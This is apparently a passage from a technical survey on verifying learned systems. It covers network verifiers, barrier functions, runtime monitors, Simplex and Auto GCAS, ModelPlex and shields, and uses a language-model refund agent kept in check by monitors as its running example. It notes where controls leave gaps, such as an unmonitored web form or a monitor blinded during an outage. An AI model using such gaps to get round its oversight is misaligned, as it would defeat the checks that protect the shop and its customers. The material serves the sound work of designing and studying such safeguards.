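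Verifiers can be wrong too. ACT, which came tenth, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. A false proof there would probably go unnoticed, because the designers had excluded nearly all problems with counterexamples from that benchmark. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. Even α,β-CROWN gave one wrong answer. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but the answer "proved" can't be checked this way, and the tools need not supply a proof. Ladner and colleagues list requiring one as a longer-term goal. Until then, the verifier is part of the trusted base. The computer's arithmetic is too, because many verifiers model the network with exact real numbers, while the deployed network rounds them.

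### The network and its environment together

An ACAS Xu property concerns the network's advice at a single moment. Whether two aircraft stay apart also depends on how they move afterwards, which determines the network's next inputs. Closed-loop verification therefore analyses the network together with a model of its environment. AJPF similarly ran a BDI program against a stub, but the states in closed-loop verification are continuous, so the verifier has to follow sets of states.

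Suppose a robot is d metres from a waste drum, and a network decides how far it moves towards the drum in the next second:

v = ReLU(0.5d − 1)

According to the environment model, the new distance is d − v. The robot starts between 4 and 6 metres away.

| Seconds | True range of distances | Range from interval bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 to 6 | 4 to 6 |
| 1 | 3 to 4 | 2 to 5 |
| 2 | 2.5 to 3 | 0.5 to 5 |
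| 3 | 2.25 to 2.5 | −1 to 5 |

After three seconds, the interval method reports a possible collision, although the robot never comes closer than 2 metres to the drum. The method pairs the shortest distance with the longest move, even though the network makes that move only when the drum is far away. Storing linear expressions would give the exact ranges here. In general, though, each step can add error, and the result covers only as many steps as the verifier computes.

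A barrier function can cover an unlimited time. It assigns a number to each state and must meet three conditions. For the robot, B(d) = d − 2 will do:

- B is at least 0 in every starting state. Here it is between 2 and 4.
- B is negative in every unsafe state. In a collision d is 0 or less, so B is −2 or less.
- If B is at least 0 now, it is at least 0 at the next step. When d is at least 2, the next distance is d − (0.5d − 1) = 0.5d + 1, which is also at least 2.

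It follows by induction, as in the proof about the one-bit refund program, that the robot never hits the drum. In this example B also halves at every step, so a robot that starts 6 metres away is within 10 centimetres of the 2-metre mark after six seconds. A quantity that keeps falling towards its minimum in this way is called a Lyapunov function, and designers can use it to prove that the system approaches a goal as well as that it avoids a danger.

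For most realistic systems, nobody can guess a suitable function. Researchers therefore train a second network, called a neural certificate, to serve as the function, and use a verifier to check the conditions. The training doesn't have to be reliable, because a bad certificate fails the check. The competition had 12 problems of this kind, for systems described by two to six numbers. The designers merged the control policy, the environment model and the certificate into a single network of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, and the conditions had to hold throughout a bounded space of states. The winner proved six of the certificates correct and found counterexamples to the other six.

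The environment model can also be a trained network. In a benchmark on drone stability, a small network imitates the drone's physics. The winner solved all 80 problems, and 68 of the solutions are proofs about the imitation, so they apply to the drone only as far as the imitation is accurate.

In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) argues that neural certificates and related methods rest on assumptions too strong for open environments. The methods either require an accurate model of whatever matters for safety, require fully known and differentiable dynamics, or do not scale. Delgrange also objects to training first and verifying afterwards when an agent has to keep adapting, because a proof about one set of weights does not carry over to the next and every update needs a new proof. He proposes that the agent instead learn a model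 of its environment that a verifier checks as learning proceeds. In his example, a delivery robot discovers a shortcut through a warehouse, and its model predicts that the route is safe because the robot has never seen the forklifts there. The verifier should mark the route as uncertified until there are more data. Delgrange presents this as a research agenda, not a working system.

### Which properties people can write down

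For an image classifier, the usual property to prove is local robustness, which means that if no pixel of a given image changes by more than ε, the classifier's answer stays the same. An engineer would rather prove that the classifier recognises every stop sign, but no one has a formula for the set of all photographs that show one.

A partial remedy is to describe the images with a second network. In one benchmark, a generative network slants a handwritten digit in various ways, and the verifier has to show that the classifier reads every resulting image correctly. The winning verifier solved all 72 problems. The proofs do not cover any variation in real handwriting that the generative network does not produce.

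Controllers and predictors are easier to specify when their inputs and outputs are measured quantities. For a network that predicts power grid settings, engineers can require the flow on each line to stay within its limits, give or take a tolerance. For a network that estimates how many database records match a query, they can require a larger input to produce a larger estimate.

The competition's sentence classifiers come closest to the refund agent. They sort sentences into two classes, for example by whether someone is asking if they are talking to a robot. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a network with one hidden layer then classifies the list. To state a property, the designers took a sentence, generated variants with the same meaning, and found the smallest 30-dimensional box containing all their lists. The verifier then had to prove that the network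 assigns the right class to every point in the box. The property held for 418 boxes and failed for 662.

Neither result translates directly into a claim about language. A counterexample is a point in the box that may not correspond to any sentence. A proof covers every point in the box, but a customer may find a wording whose point is outside it. The proof also does not cover the language model that produces the numbers.

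"Harmless" is even harder to express as a formula. A language model takes in and produces strings of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Designers can write a formula requiring that the output never contain a particular string, or that no refund call appear while v is 0. But whether a text does harm also depends on the circumstances and the reader. The sentence "Your refund is on its way" is harmless only if the shop has paid, and the right dose for an adult may be dangerous for a child. A formula for "harmless" would have to include facts about readers and what they do next. Designers could get a formula by defining a harmful output as one that a certain classifier labels harmful, but the theorem would then be only as good as the classifier, which is another trained network.

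So the first obstacle to proving a network "harmless" is that there is no statement to prove. The refund rule does provide one, but proving it about the network would require bounds on a model with billions of parameters across every conversation a customer could have with it. The competition's winner left more than a third of the problems unsolved on vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters. Ladner and colleagues cite a September 2026 attempt to extend bounds of this kind to large GPT models.

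### Cheap proofs about ordinary code

Proofs about ordinary software used to take experts years, but they are now much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

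The project started from fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of machine-generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Even a ten-byte input can take about 10²⁴ different values, so fuzzing covers only a small sample. A proof covers them all. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the theorems state that a program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers put in the code). They have clear limits:

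- They apply to 239 entry points, so code that cannot be reached from one of these is not covered.
- The input must be smaller than 64 megabytes.
- The program runs in a model of Linux on RISC-V, an open processor design, and the model has to match the real machine.
- A program that never crashes can still compute the wrong answer.

The choice of processor matters because most servers use x86 chips, which are harder to model. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a machine-checked proof covering a whole x86 program running as a Linux process. Both projects prove properties of the compiled program rather than the source code, so a compiler bug can't invalidate the result.

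Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if the language model writing the proofs invents nonsense, because a small proof checker rejects every invalid proof and the model has to try again. Network verifiers mostly lack this safeguard, as the competition's wrong answers showed.

The same models already help to build verifiers, as Vibecheck shows, but they start with two disadvantages when the theorems are about networks instead of ordinary code. First, ordinary code usually works for reasons its programmers could explain, and a proof can follow those reasons. For example, a loop stays within an array because a counter never exceeds the array's length. A trained network comes without such reasons, so the verifier has to fall back on bounds and case splits, and the number of cases can grow exponentially. Second, a better prover doesn't help if nobody can state the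 property. Nobody has a formula for "harmless" for any language model, whereas "never crashes" means the same for all 123 libraries.

For the refund agent, proofs that take less work to produce are most useful in the software around the language model. The one-bit program withholds refunds reliably only if v cannot become 1 without a successful identity check. One common failure is a memory error elsewhere in the same process that overwrites v, which proofs of memory safety rule out. Engineers could also prove that the shop's software sends every refund call through the one-bit program, and that customers' text never enters the channel reserved for the identity tool's results. These proofs do not require knowledge of the network's weights, and they remain valid when the shop switches models.

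Someone still has to choose the right theorems to prove. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss an Anthropic engineer who had Claude formalise the company's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents of this kind. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes for bugs and timing errors. Tolmach and Klaus welcome this as a way to find bugs but argue that it does not establish that the code is correct, because a checked proof covers only its own model and specification. They write that as proofs become easier to produce, choosing the model and specification becomes the bottleneck. For example, a proof checker would accept a proof that v is 1 before every refund, although that property still allows a verified customer to collect a stranger's refund.

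## Runtime monitors: what can be detected and stopped

A runtime monitor is a program that reads a trace as a system produces it and reports whether the trace satisfies a specification, violates it or is inconclusive. It does not need the network's weights, so it works the same way on a large language model and the four-plan BDI agent. The shop can generate a monitor automatically from the refund rule, ¬refund W verified (no refund before verification).

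### From a formula to an automaton

An LTL formula is true or false of an infinite trace, but a monitor has read only the beginning of one. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2011) therefore uses three verdicts: "true" if every infinite continuation of the trace so far satisfies the formula, "false" if none does, and "undecided" otherwise. With only two verdicts, the monitor would have to classify a conversation that has just begun as obeying or breaking the refund rule, when both are still possible.

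Their construction has four steps:

1. Translate the formula into a Büchi automaton, a finite diagram of states and arrows that accepts exactly the infinite traces satisfying the formula. Do the same for the formula's negation.
2. In each automaton, find the dead states, from which it can no longer accept any trace.
3. Feed the events of the actual trace to both automata. If the formula's automaton has only dead states left, the verdict is "false". If the negation's automaton has only dead states left, the verdict is "true". Otherwise it is "undecided".
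4. Combine the two automata into one machine that is in a single state at a time, and merge states that behave alike.

For the refund rule, the result has three states, one for each verdict. It starts as undecided.

| Trace so far | Can a continuation satisfy the rule? | Can a continuation break it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| greet | yes | yes | undecided |
| greet, verified | yes | no | true, permanently |
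| greet, refund | no | yes | false, permanently |

The monitor gives each verdict at the earliest possible event, and later events cannot change a verdict of "true" or "false". But "true" means only that the run satisfies this formula, which still permits refunds on a stranger's order.

The strong until version of the rule, ¬refund U verified, produces the same monitor. The two formulas differ only on conversations in which neither a refund nor a successful check ever happens, and a monitor cannot identify such a conversation from a finite trace.

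Another technique, formula progression, replaces the formula after each event with what the rest of the trace must satisfy. A greeting leaves the refund rule unchanged, a successful check turns it into "true", and an early refund turns it into "false". In *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations*, Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2024) prove the technique sound and complete for finite traces and check the proofs with a proof assistant. The checked proofs are useful because the monitor is part of the trusted base.

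### Rules that never get a verdict

The shop's other rule, G(request → F answered), requires an answer to every request. However a conversation has gone so far, the agent could still answer every request, or a customer could make one that the agent never answers. The verdict is therefore "undecided" after every finite trace, and the monitor has only one state.

Bauer and colleagues call the beginning of a trace "ugly" if no further events could lead to a verdict. A formula is monitorable if it has no ugly beginnings. All safety properties are monitorable, and so are properties like "F verified", which a single event can establish. Some formulas of neither kind are also monitorable, such as "p or q holds until r, or p holds forever". An event r makes this formula true, and a step with none of p, q or r makes it false.

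Monitorability requires only that a verdict remain possible. In the last example, the trace that repeats p forever satisfies the formula and the trace that repeats q forever violates it, but the monitor returns "undecided" throughout both.

Engineers often write formulas that they cannot monitor. Bauer and colleagues built monitors for 97 formulas from real projects, and 43 of the monitors consisted of a single undecided state. The other 54 were small, with about as many states as the length of the formula, although in theory the number of states can grow doubly exponentially with that length.

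A ten-step deadline makes violations of the answering rule detectable. The monitor counts the steps since the oldest open request and returns "false" when the count passes ten. It never returns "true", because a later request may still miss the deadline.

### What a monitor can enforce

If a monitor reads the log after the event, the shop has already lost the money by the time the verdict is "false". To prevent the refund, the monitor must receive the call before the payment tool executes it. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, asked which policies a monitor can enforce if its only power is to halt the program. The monitor observes the steps of one run, without access to future steps or to other runs that might have happened. Schneider showed that it can enforce only safety properties, for three reasons:

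- The monitor judges each run separately, so the policy must be a condition on individual runs.
- The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor can't accept a forbidden beginning in the hope that later steps will put it right.
- If the monitor rejects a run, it must do so after finitely many steps.

The first condition excludes some important policies, such as a requirement that the agent's replies reveal nothing about other customers' orders. Whether a reply reveals anything depends partly on what the agent would have written if those orders had been different, and a single run doesn't contain that information. Designers can enforce a stricter safety property instead. Schneider's example forbids a program from sending any message after it has read a file, which prevents leaks but also blocks harmless messages.

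A monitor of this kind can't enforce every safety property either. "Every request gets an answer within ten steps" is a safety property, but if the agent has been silent for nine steps, halting it will not produce an answer.

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) describes monitors that can also suppress an action while the program continues, or insert an action of their own. This lets them enforce some properties that are not safety properties. (Lujo Bauer is not the Andreas Bauer of the three verdicts.)

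Suppose the shop requires a ledger entry after every refund. If a halting monitor lets the refund through, the agent may stop before it makes the entry. An editing monitor can hold back the refund call until the agent tries to make the entry, then release both together. If the agent never tries to make the entry, no refund takes place. This works only if the agent can continue without the result of the refund call.

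An editing monitor can even enforce the answering rule. After nine silent steps, it could insert the message "A colleague will reply to you today". The formula would then hold in every run, although a customer might not consider that message an answer.

### When enforcement works

Every relevant action has to pass through the monitor. Refunds paid through the forgotten web form would not change its verdict.

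The monitor also needs to observe the facts the formula mentions. Suppose the identity tool's results stop reaching the monitor during an outage, and the agent then pays the refund. A verdict of "false" may be unfair to the agent, and "undecided" wrongly implies that later events could settle the question. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) adds further verdicts, including one for traces that no continuation can show to satisfy or violate the property. The shop must still decide how to enforce the rule in such cases, and the cautious choice is to block the refund.

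Finally, the monitor has to reach its verdict while the system can still act on it. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) classes a violation as recoverable if the system can still discard or undo the decision, for instance before a command reaches a motor. A refund call held by the monitor is recoverable, but once the transfer is complete, the bank may be unable to reverse it.

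### Simplex: a simple controller in reserve

Blocking is an easy remedy for the refund agent because the shop loses no money while a call waits. An aircraft can't just block a command and do nothing. The Simplex architecture therefore pairs an unverified controller with a simple verified one that can take over.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but not a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the items, but not change, add or delete any, and then check whether the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the items instead. The output is always correct, even if a person sorts the items by hand in place of the fast program.

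It is often impossible to tell whether a steering command is correct, but engineers can check whether the simple controller could still recover after it. Suppose a car is driving towards a wall at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 40 metres to stop. At 50 metres from the wall it is safe. At 30 metres it will crash, although it hasn't hit anything yet. The switch accepts a command only if the car could still stop in time afterwards, and otherwise it brakes. If the car starts in a safe state, it follows by induction that it never hits the wall, whatever the unverified controller does. (Shields, the subject of the next section, also look ahead to future states.)

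Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has complex normal flight software and a backup that uses control laws from the older 747. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the backup can handle. Sha adds that the normal software must not be able to corrupt the backup, and that the backup must run on time.

*Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) drops the requirement to verify the backup in advance. ("CPS" stands for cyber-physical systems, in which computers interact with the physical world.) Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) explain in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that a monitor can instead check each escape route the backup proposes. If the backup fails to find a new safe route, the system follows the last one that passed.

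Hobbs and colleagues also describe how several backups can conflict. If an aircraft is about to both hit the ground and leave its permitted area, the system may avoid the ground first and cross the boundary. By contrast, monitors that can only halt a program are easy to combine, because running them together enforces all of their policies.

A car can avoid collisions and still fail to reach its destination. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that work on Simplex-style driving has mainly dealt with local safety, such as avoiding collisions. It proposes checking whether each high-level command also leaves the vehicle able to reach its checkpoints within its remaining budget.

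### Auto GCAS

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) applies the Simplex idea to the F-16 fighter, with the human pilot as the unverified controller. It keeps predicting the path the aircraft would take if it started its recovery manoeuvre now, and compares it with a stored terrain map. If the path comes within a safety margin of the terrain, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at about 5 g.

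In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. Hobbs and colleagues report that the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Lockheed Martin, which helped to develop the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS), credits it with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014 on its undated page *Auto GCAS*. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, also undated, gives 11 F-16s and 12 pilots. Counting saves takes some judgement. According to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*, the Air Force Safety Center counted three incidents with another fighter, the F-22, as saves,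 while Lockheed Martin counted only one. These counts also don't give a success rate, because they leave out any crashes that the system failed to prevent. The laboratory says Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of the F-16 deaths that occur when pilots fly a working aircraft into the ground. U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) reports that the Air Force was still expanding and upgrading the system in May 2026.

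Hobbs and colleagues list the collision-avoidance system's requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. The system must not activate during landing or refuelling, at very low speed, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed, and pilots can switch it off. Any guarantee against collisions therefore excludes these cases. False alarms could also lead pilots to turn the system off, and one pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably be enough. The designers therefore measured how late pilots themselves would pull up, and timed the system to act after that point.

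### ModelPlex: checking the model against the world

The guarantee of a Simplex system depends on a model of how the aircraft or car responds to commands. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) describes ModelPlex, which produces monitors that check whether the real system still matches the model. Engineers first prove that a mathematical model of the controller and its surroundings is safe. ModelPlex then derives a condition on the measurements before and after each step that holds only if the model allows the step, and proves that the condition is correct. Most of the proof is done before the system runs, and checking the condition against the measurements during the run completes it.

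Platzer, for example, models a bouncing ball that loses no energy when it bounces, and proves that it never rises above the height from which it fell. The monitor accepts a bounce only if the ball leaves the ground as fast as it arrived. A ball that falls from one metre lands at about 4.4 metres per second, but a real one might leave at 3.5, so the monitor reports a violation at the first bounce. This violation means only that the proof no longer applies. The ball stays lower than the model predicts, so it is in no danger of rising too high.

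If a controller proposes an action outside the model, the monitor can reject it and use a safe fallback. Platzer treats learned controllers as unverified code, so the method works for them too. If the surroundings depart from the model, however, there is no action to reject. The monitor can raise an alarm and start the fallback, but engineers proved the fallback safe in the same model, so the proof no longer applies.

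The shop could similarly test its proof's assumption that money leaves only through the refund tool. A monitor could compare each hour's withdrawals from the refund account with the refunds it has allowed. If someone takes money through the forgotten web form, the totals will differ. The shop will already have lost some money, but it will know within an hour that the assumption is false.

### One run or all runs

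Unlike a model checker, a monitor checks only the run it observes, so, as Bauer and colleagues note, it works on black boxes, for which nobody has a model. If the shop's monitor returns no "false" verdict for a year, the agent broke no monitored rule in that year's conversations, but we still don't know how the network would have responded to messages that no customer sent.

A monitor that blocks actions can offer more, because designers can prove things about the monitor. The proof about the one-bit refund program covers every conversation, but it applies to the network and the program together.

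| | What it covers | If the shop changes the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor that only reports | The run that happened | The monitor still works |
| Monitor that blocks, with a proof about the monitor | Every run of the network and monitor together | The proof still holds |
| Design-time proof about the network | Every run that the environment model allows | The shop needs a new proof |

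Hobbs and colleagues point out that this kind of assurance gets no harder as the unverified controller becomes more complex, but they do not consider it a substitute for some confidence in that controller. Suppose the monitor blocks 500 refund calls a day. The shop pays no unverified refunds, but its agent still makes those calls, and they would succeed if someone connected it directly to the payment tool. A design-time proof that the network never makes such a call would rule this out.

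## Shields: limiting a learned policy to provably safe actions

A shield accepts a command if some choice of later actions could still keep the system safe, whereas a Simplex switch requires that one particular backup controller could still recover. To build a shield, engineers write a model of the environment, and a program computes in advance the states from which the system can stay safe forever. During the run, the shield only checks that each action keeps the system within these states.

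### A cart and a wall

Suppose a learned policy drives a cart towards a wall. The cart is d metres from the wall and moves at v metres per step. At each step the policy can lower v by 1, keep it, or raise it by 1, and d then falls by the new v. The speed never drops below 0, and the cart crashes if d falls below 0.

A cart that brakes at every step covers (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 metres before it stops, which adds up to v(v − 1)/2. Since nothing avoids the wall better than full braking, the cart can stay safe exactly when

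d ≥ v(v − 1)/2

At d = 5 and v = 3 it needs 3 metres, so it is still safe. Holding this speed causes no crash in that step, but it leaves the cart at d = 2 with v = 3. Even full braking then takes it to d = 0 and next to d = −1. Speeding up is worse, so the shield allows only braking. At speed 3, the full list is:

| Distance | Actions the shield allows |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | none, because a crash is already certain |
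| 3 to 5 | brake |
| 6 to 9 | brake or hold |
| 10 or more | brake, hold or speed up |

The three-verdict monitor of the last section would still report "undecided" at d = 2, because it has no model of how carts move.

### Solving a safety game

For most systems nobody has a neat formula for the safe states, so a program computes them by solving a safety game. One player, the system, chooses actions. The other player, the environment, chooses what happens next from the outcomes that the model allows. The system wins if the play never reaches an unsafe state. The states from which it can win, whatever the environment does, form the winning region. The program finds them by elimination:

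1. Start with all the states that are not themselves unsafe.
2. Remove every state in which each available action could lead outside the remaining set.
3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing left to remove.

For the cart at speed 3, the first pass removes d = 0 and d = 1, because even a braking cart moves 2 metres. The second pass removes d = 2, because braking there leads to d = 0 at speed 2, which the first pass removed. Later passes remove nothing more at this speed.

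So far the environment has been deterministic. Suppose a gust of wind may push a moving cart one extra metre in any step. The shield must allow for a gust in every step, so at speed 3 the cart needs 5 metres to stop instead of 3. Even if the wind never blows, the program counts d = 4 as lost at this speed.

The time this takes is proportional to the number of states and transitions, but each added variable multiplies the number of states. With 100 distances and 10 speeds, one cart has 1,000 states, and ten such carts together have 10³⁰. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reduces the work by examining, during the run, only what can happen within a fixed number of steps, so the guarantee covers only those steps. A shield that looked two steps ahead would let the cart hold its speed at d = 5, since the crash comes in the third step.

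### Shields for circuits

The word comes from hardware design. Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015), in *Shield Synthesis*, proposed attaching a small circuit to a large one that is too complex to verify. Their example is a controller for the traffic lights where a farm road crosses a highway. The controller may take account of pedestrians, the weather and the time of day, but the shield enforces only three rules:

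- The two roads never have a green light at the same time.
- Both lights are red when an emergency vehicle approaches.
- The green light never passes from one road to the other without a step in which both are red.

A shield that kept both lights red forever would satisfy all three rules. Bloem and colleagues therefore also require minimum interference: the shield changes the controller's output only when it has to, and as little as possible. The shield also cannot halt, as Schneider's monitors do, or wait, as edit automata can, because a circuit must produce an output at every tick.

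When a shield corrects a faulty controller's output, it may not know which safe output the controller should have produced. If the farm road has the green light and the controller turns both lights green, the correct output might have been to keep the farm road green or to turn both lights red. The shield keeps track of both possibilities until later outputs rule one out. It may deviate from the controller's output for at most k steps after a violation. If a second violation occurs within that time, the shield still enforces the rules but no longer keeps its changes small.

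Bloem and colleagues generated the traffic-light shield in a fraction of a second, and it had 41 logic gates and five memory elements. They then planted a bug that made a controller skip the all-red step if the last car left the farm road at a rare moment. The shield works with any controller, so it needs no information about such bugs.

### Before or after the policy's choice

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to policies that learn by trial and error. In one example, a policy controls the valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, and up to 1 litre a second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep its setting for three seconds after each switch.

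The game has 602 states. The resulting shield prevents the policy from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of full inflow could add 6 litres. When the level falls too low, the shield makes the policy open the valve. Between these limits, the policy can learn which water levels need the least energy for heating, without anyone having to specify them in advance.

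Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places for a shield. A preemptive shield comes before the policy's choice and gives it a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield comes after the choice and replaces an unsafe action with a safe one. The second kind also works with a finished policy that has no way of reading a list. The policy can rank several actions, and the shield then takes the first safe one. (Some later papers use "pre-shielding" and "post-shielding" for shielding during training and after it.)

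The one-bit refund program is a post-posed shield for a very easy game. Declining to pay is always possible and never breaks the refund rule, so the game is not lost until the agent has paid an unverified customer. The program therefore needs no look-ahead, whereas a shield for a cart does, because staying still is not an option for the cart.

### Any policy, if the model is right

Let E be the environment model, and suppose the cart starts in the winning region. Then for every policy π, trained or not,

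E, (π with the shield) ⊨ G(d ≥ 0)

Every state in the winning region has at least one action that the shield allows, because the elimination removed any state without one. Every allowed action keeps the cart in the region, whatever the environment does. No state in the region is a crash, so by induction the cart never crashes.

The proof assumes nothing about the policy π, so it also covers a policy that still acts at random early in training, one that a supplier keeps secret, and one that changes every night. A network verifier has to follow ranges of values through the layers of one particular network, but the cart's game has 1,000 states however many weights the policy has. No other method described so far gives as strong a guarantee for a learned system that has to plan ahead.

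Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that their shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and with everything observed so far, that action would bring a risk of violation that no later choice could remove. The shield may still block actions that are harmless in the real environment. For example, if the model includes gusts but the cart runs indoors, the cart will brake earlier than it needs to.

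Alshiekh and colleagues require the shield to work only in environments that fit the model. If the environment does something the model excludes, their game counts the play as won, and the shield allows every action from then on. Engineers would therefore benefit from adding a monitor like ModelPlex, which raises an alarm when the world departs from the model. An incomplete model can also do harm from the start, as in Yang and colleagues' car-racing simulation, where the shield did not account for inertia.

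### What shielding does to training

A learning algorithm can treat a shielded environment as an ordinary one with fewer actions or different consequences. Alshiekh and colleagues use this to show that algorithms which converge on the best policy in ordinary environments will, with a shield, converge on the best policy the shield permits, provided that the policy also receives the shield's state as an input.

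When a post-posed shield replaces an action, designers have to decide what the policy should learn from it. Suppose the policy proposes holding the cart's speed at d = 5 and the shield brakes instead. Designers can penalise the policy for its proposal or give it the reward for braking. The second option doesn't discourage unsafe proposals, because the shield always replaces them with safe actions. Penalties discourage them but don't guarantee that they stop, so the shield has to stay on after training under either option.

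Penalties can also make the policy too cautious. Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields with and without penalties for unsafe proposals in a 15 × 9 grid where a robot had to avoid a moving opponent. The robot found the shortest route only when it ranked three actions at each step and received no penalty. Otherwise, it found a worse route.

In the other experiments, shielding did not reduce reward and often sped up learning. A simulated car learning to drive round a block was still crashing at the end of training without a shield, but with one it never crashed and learned faster. In the video game Seaquest, where a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out, the shield prevented every violation and left the score unchanged. The shields for the grids and the car took two seconds or less to compute. These are small problems with good models, so the results are weak evidence of how much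 a shield would reduce reward in a messier setting.

### When every action carries some risk

Suppose each attempt to brake fails with probability 0.01, leaving the speed unchanged. At d = 3 and v = 3, the cart needs three successful attempts in a row, so it crashes with probability 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. At d = 6, it can survive any single failure, and the probability of a crash falls to about 0.04%.

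In a safety game, the environment could make every attempt fail. No moving cart would then be safe at any distance, so the shield would never let the cart move. Designers who want the cart to move have to accept some probability of a crash and use a probabilistic shield. The model is then a Markov decision process (MDP), which gives the probability of each outcome of each action.

A simple probabilistic shield compares each action with the safest one available and blocks any action that adds too much risk. This limits the risk added at each step, but not the total risk over a run. Suppose the limit is one percentage point, and a robot can take a shortcut that has a 0.9% chance of an accident. The shield allows the shortcut every time, and after 100 shortcuts there is about a 60% chance that the robot has had an accident.

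An ordinary shield for a safety game is both safe and fully permissive, meaning that it makes every policy safe and never interferes with a policy that is already safe. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) proved that if designers accept a crash probability strictly between 0 and 1 over the whole run, some environments have no shield that is both.

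The proof uses a cart that reaches a fork in a track and goes left or right with probability 0.5 each. On either branch, the policy can drive carefully, which never causes a crash, or recklessly, which always does. The designers accept a crash probability of up to 0.5, so a policy that is reckless on only one branch is acceptable, but one that is reckless on both is not. If the shield allows reckless driving on the left, it must block it on the right, and so interferes with the policy that is reckless only on the right. If it blocks reckless driving on the left, it interferes with the policy that is reckless only there. The shield observes only one run, but the crash probability also depends on what the policy would have done on the other branch.

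Heck and colleagues offer several compromises. An optimistic shield assumes that the policy would have been as careful as possible on the other branch. It never interferes with a safe policy, but at the fork it allows recklessness on both branches. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the other branch, so at the fork it allows no recklessness. A saturated shield allows recklessness on one branch, fixed in advance, and could not allow more without becoming unsafe. To approximate a saturated shield, their program starts from the strictest shield and adds choices from a log of the policy's behaviour, as long as the worst permitted policy stays within the limit.

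The program can also build the shield while the policy runs, but it may change the shield only between runs. A shield that changed during a run would allow reckless actions on whichever side of the fork the cart took. The cart would then always crash, even though each version of the shield would be safe on its own.

Tests of these shields used small grid worlds and a power-management problem. The table shows a delivery drone that ignores safety, where the accepted probability of a bad outcome, such as a collision, is 20%.

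| Shield | Probability of a bad outcome | Share of actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | all |
| Strict shield | 0% | 20.7% |
| Step-by-step risk limit | 24.0% | all |
| Built while running | 16.0% | 53.8% |
| Built from a log | 20.0% | 65.6% |
| Built from a log, ignores the past | 5.4% | 23.9% |

The step-by-step limit had no effect here, while both history-dependent shields kept risk within the accepted level and allowed far more actions than the strict shield. They could still restrict a policy that needed no shield. A more cautious drone had a 1.4% chance of a bad outcome on its own, yet the shield built from a log blocked about 14% of its actions.

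The shield built while running was also slower and used more memory. On the drone problem, it answered about 700 queries a second and used about 430 megabytes, compared with 2,700 queries and 2 megabytes for the strict shield. All the guarantees depend on the designers knowing the MDP's probabilities exactly. If the cart's brakes fail 5% of the time instead of 1%, the crash probability at d = 3 and v = 3 is about 14%.

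### States the shield cannot see

The cart's shield needs the true values of d and v. If the distance sensor may be wrong by a metre in either direction, a reading of 6 means the distance could be 5, so the shield must allow only braking. Assuming the worst case is enough for the cart because braking is the safest action in every state. Other systems may have no such action. Suppose a robot has to turn now, and there is a pit on either its left or its right. It could avoid the pit if it knew which side the pit was on, but neither turn is safe in both cases. The program then has to solve a game over sets of possible states, and n states have 2ⁿ subsets.

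Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, treat limited vision as a changing safety rule. Their simulated robot sees obstacles only within a small square around it, so the places it must avoid change as it moves. Even on their coarsest grid, the square has 400 cells, so preparing a shield for every arrangement of obstacles would require 2⁴⁰⁰ shields.

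They instead compute one shield for each cell beforehand, as if that cell contained an obstacle. During the run, a program selects the shields for the cells that do contain obstacles and allows only the actions that all of them permit. This can leave states with no permitted action, for example when one shield allows only a left turn and another only a right turn. The program then removes those states, along with any states from which the robot could be forced into them.

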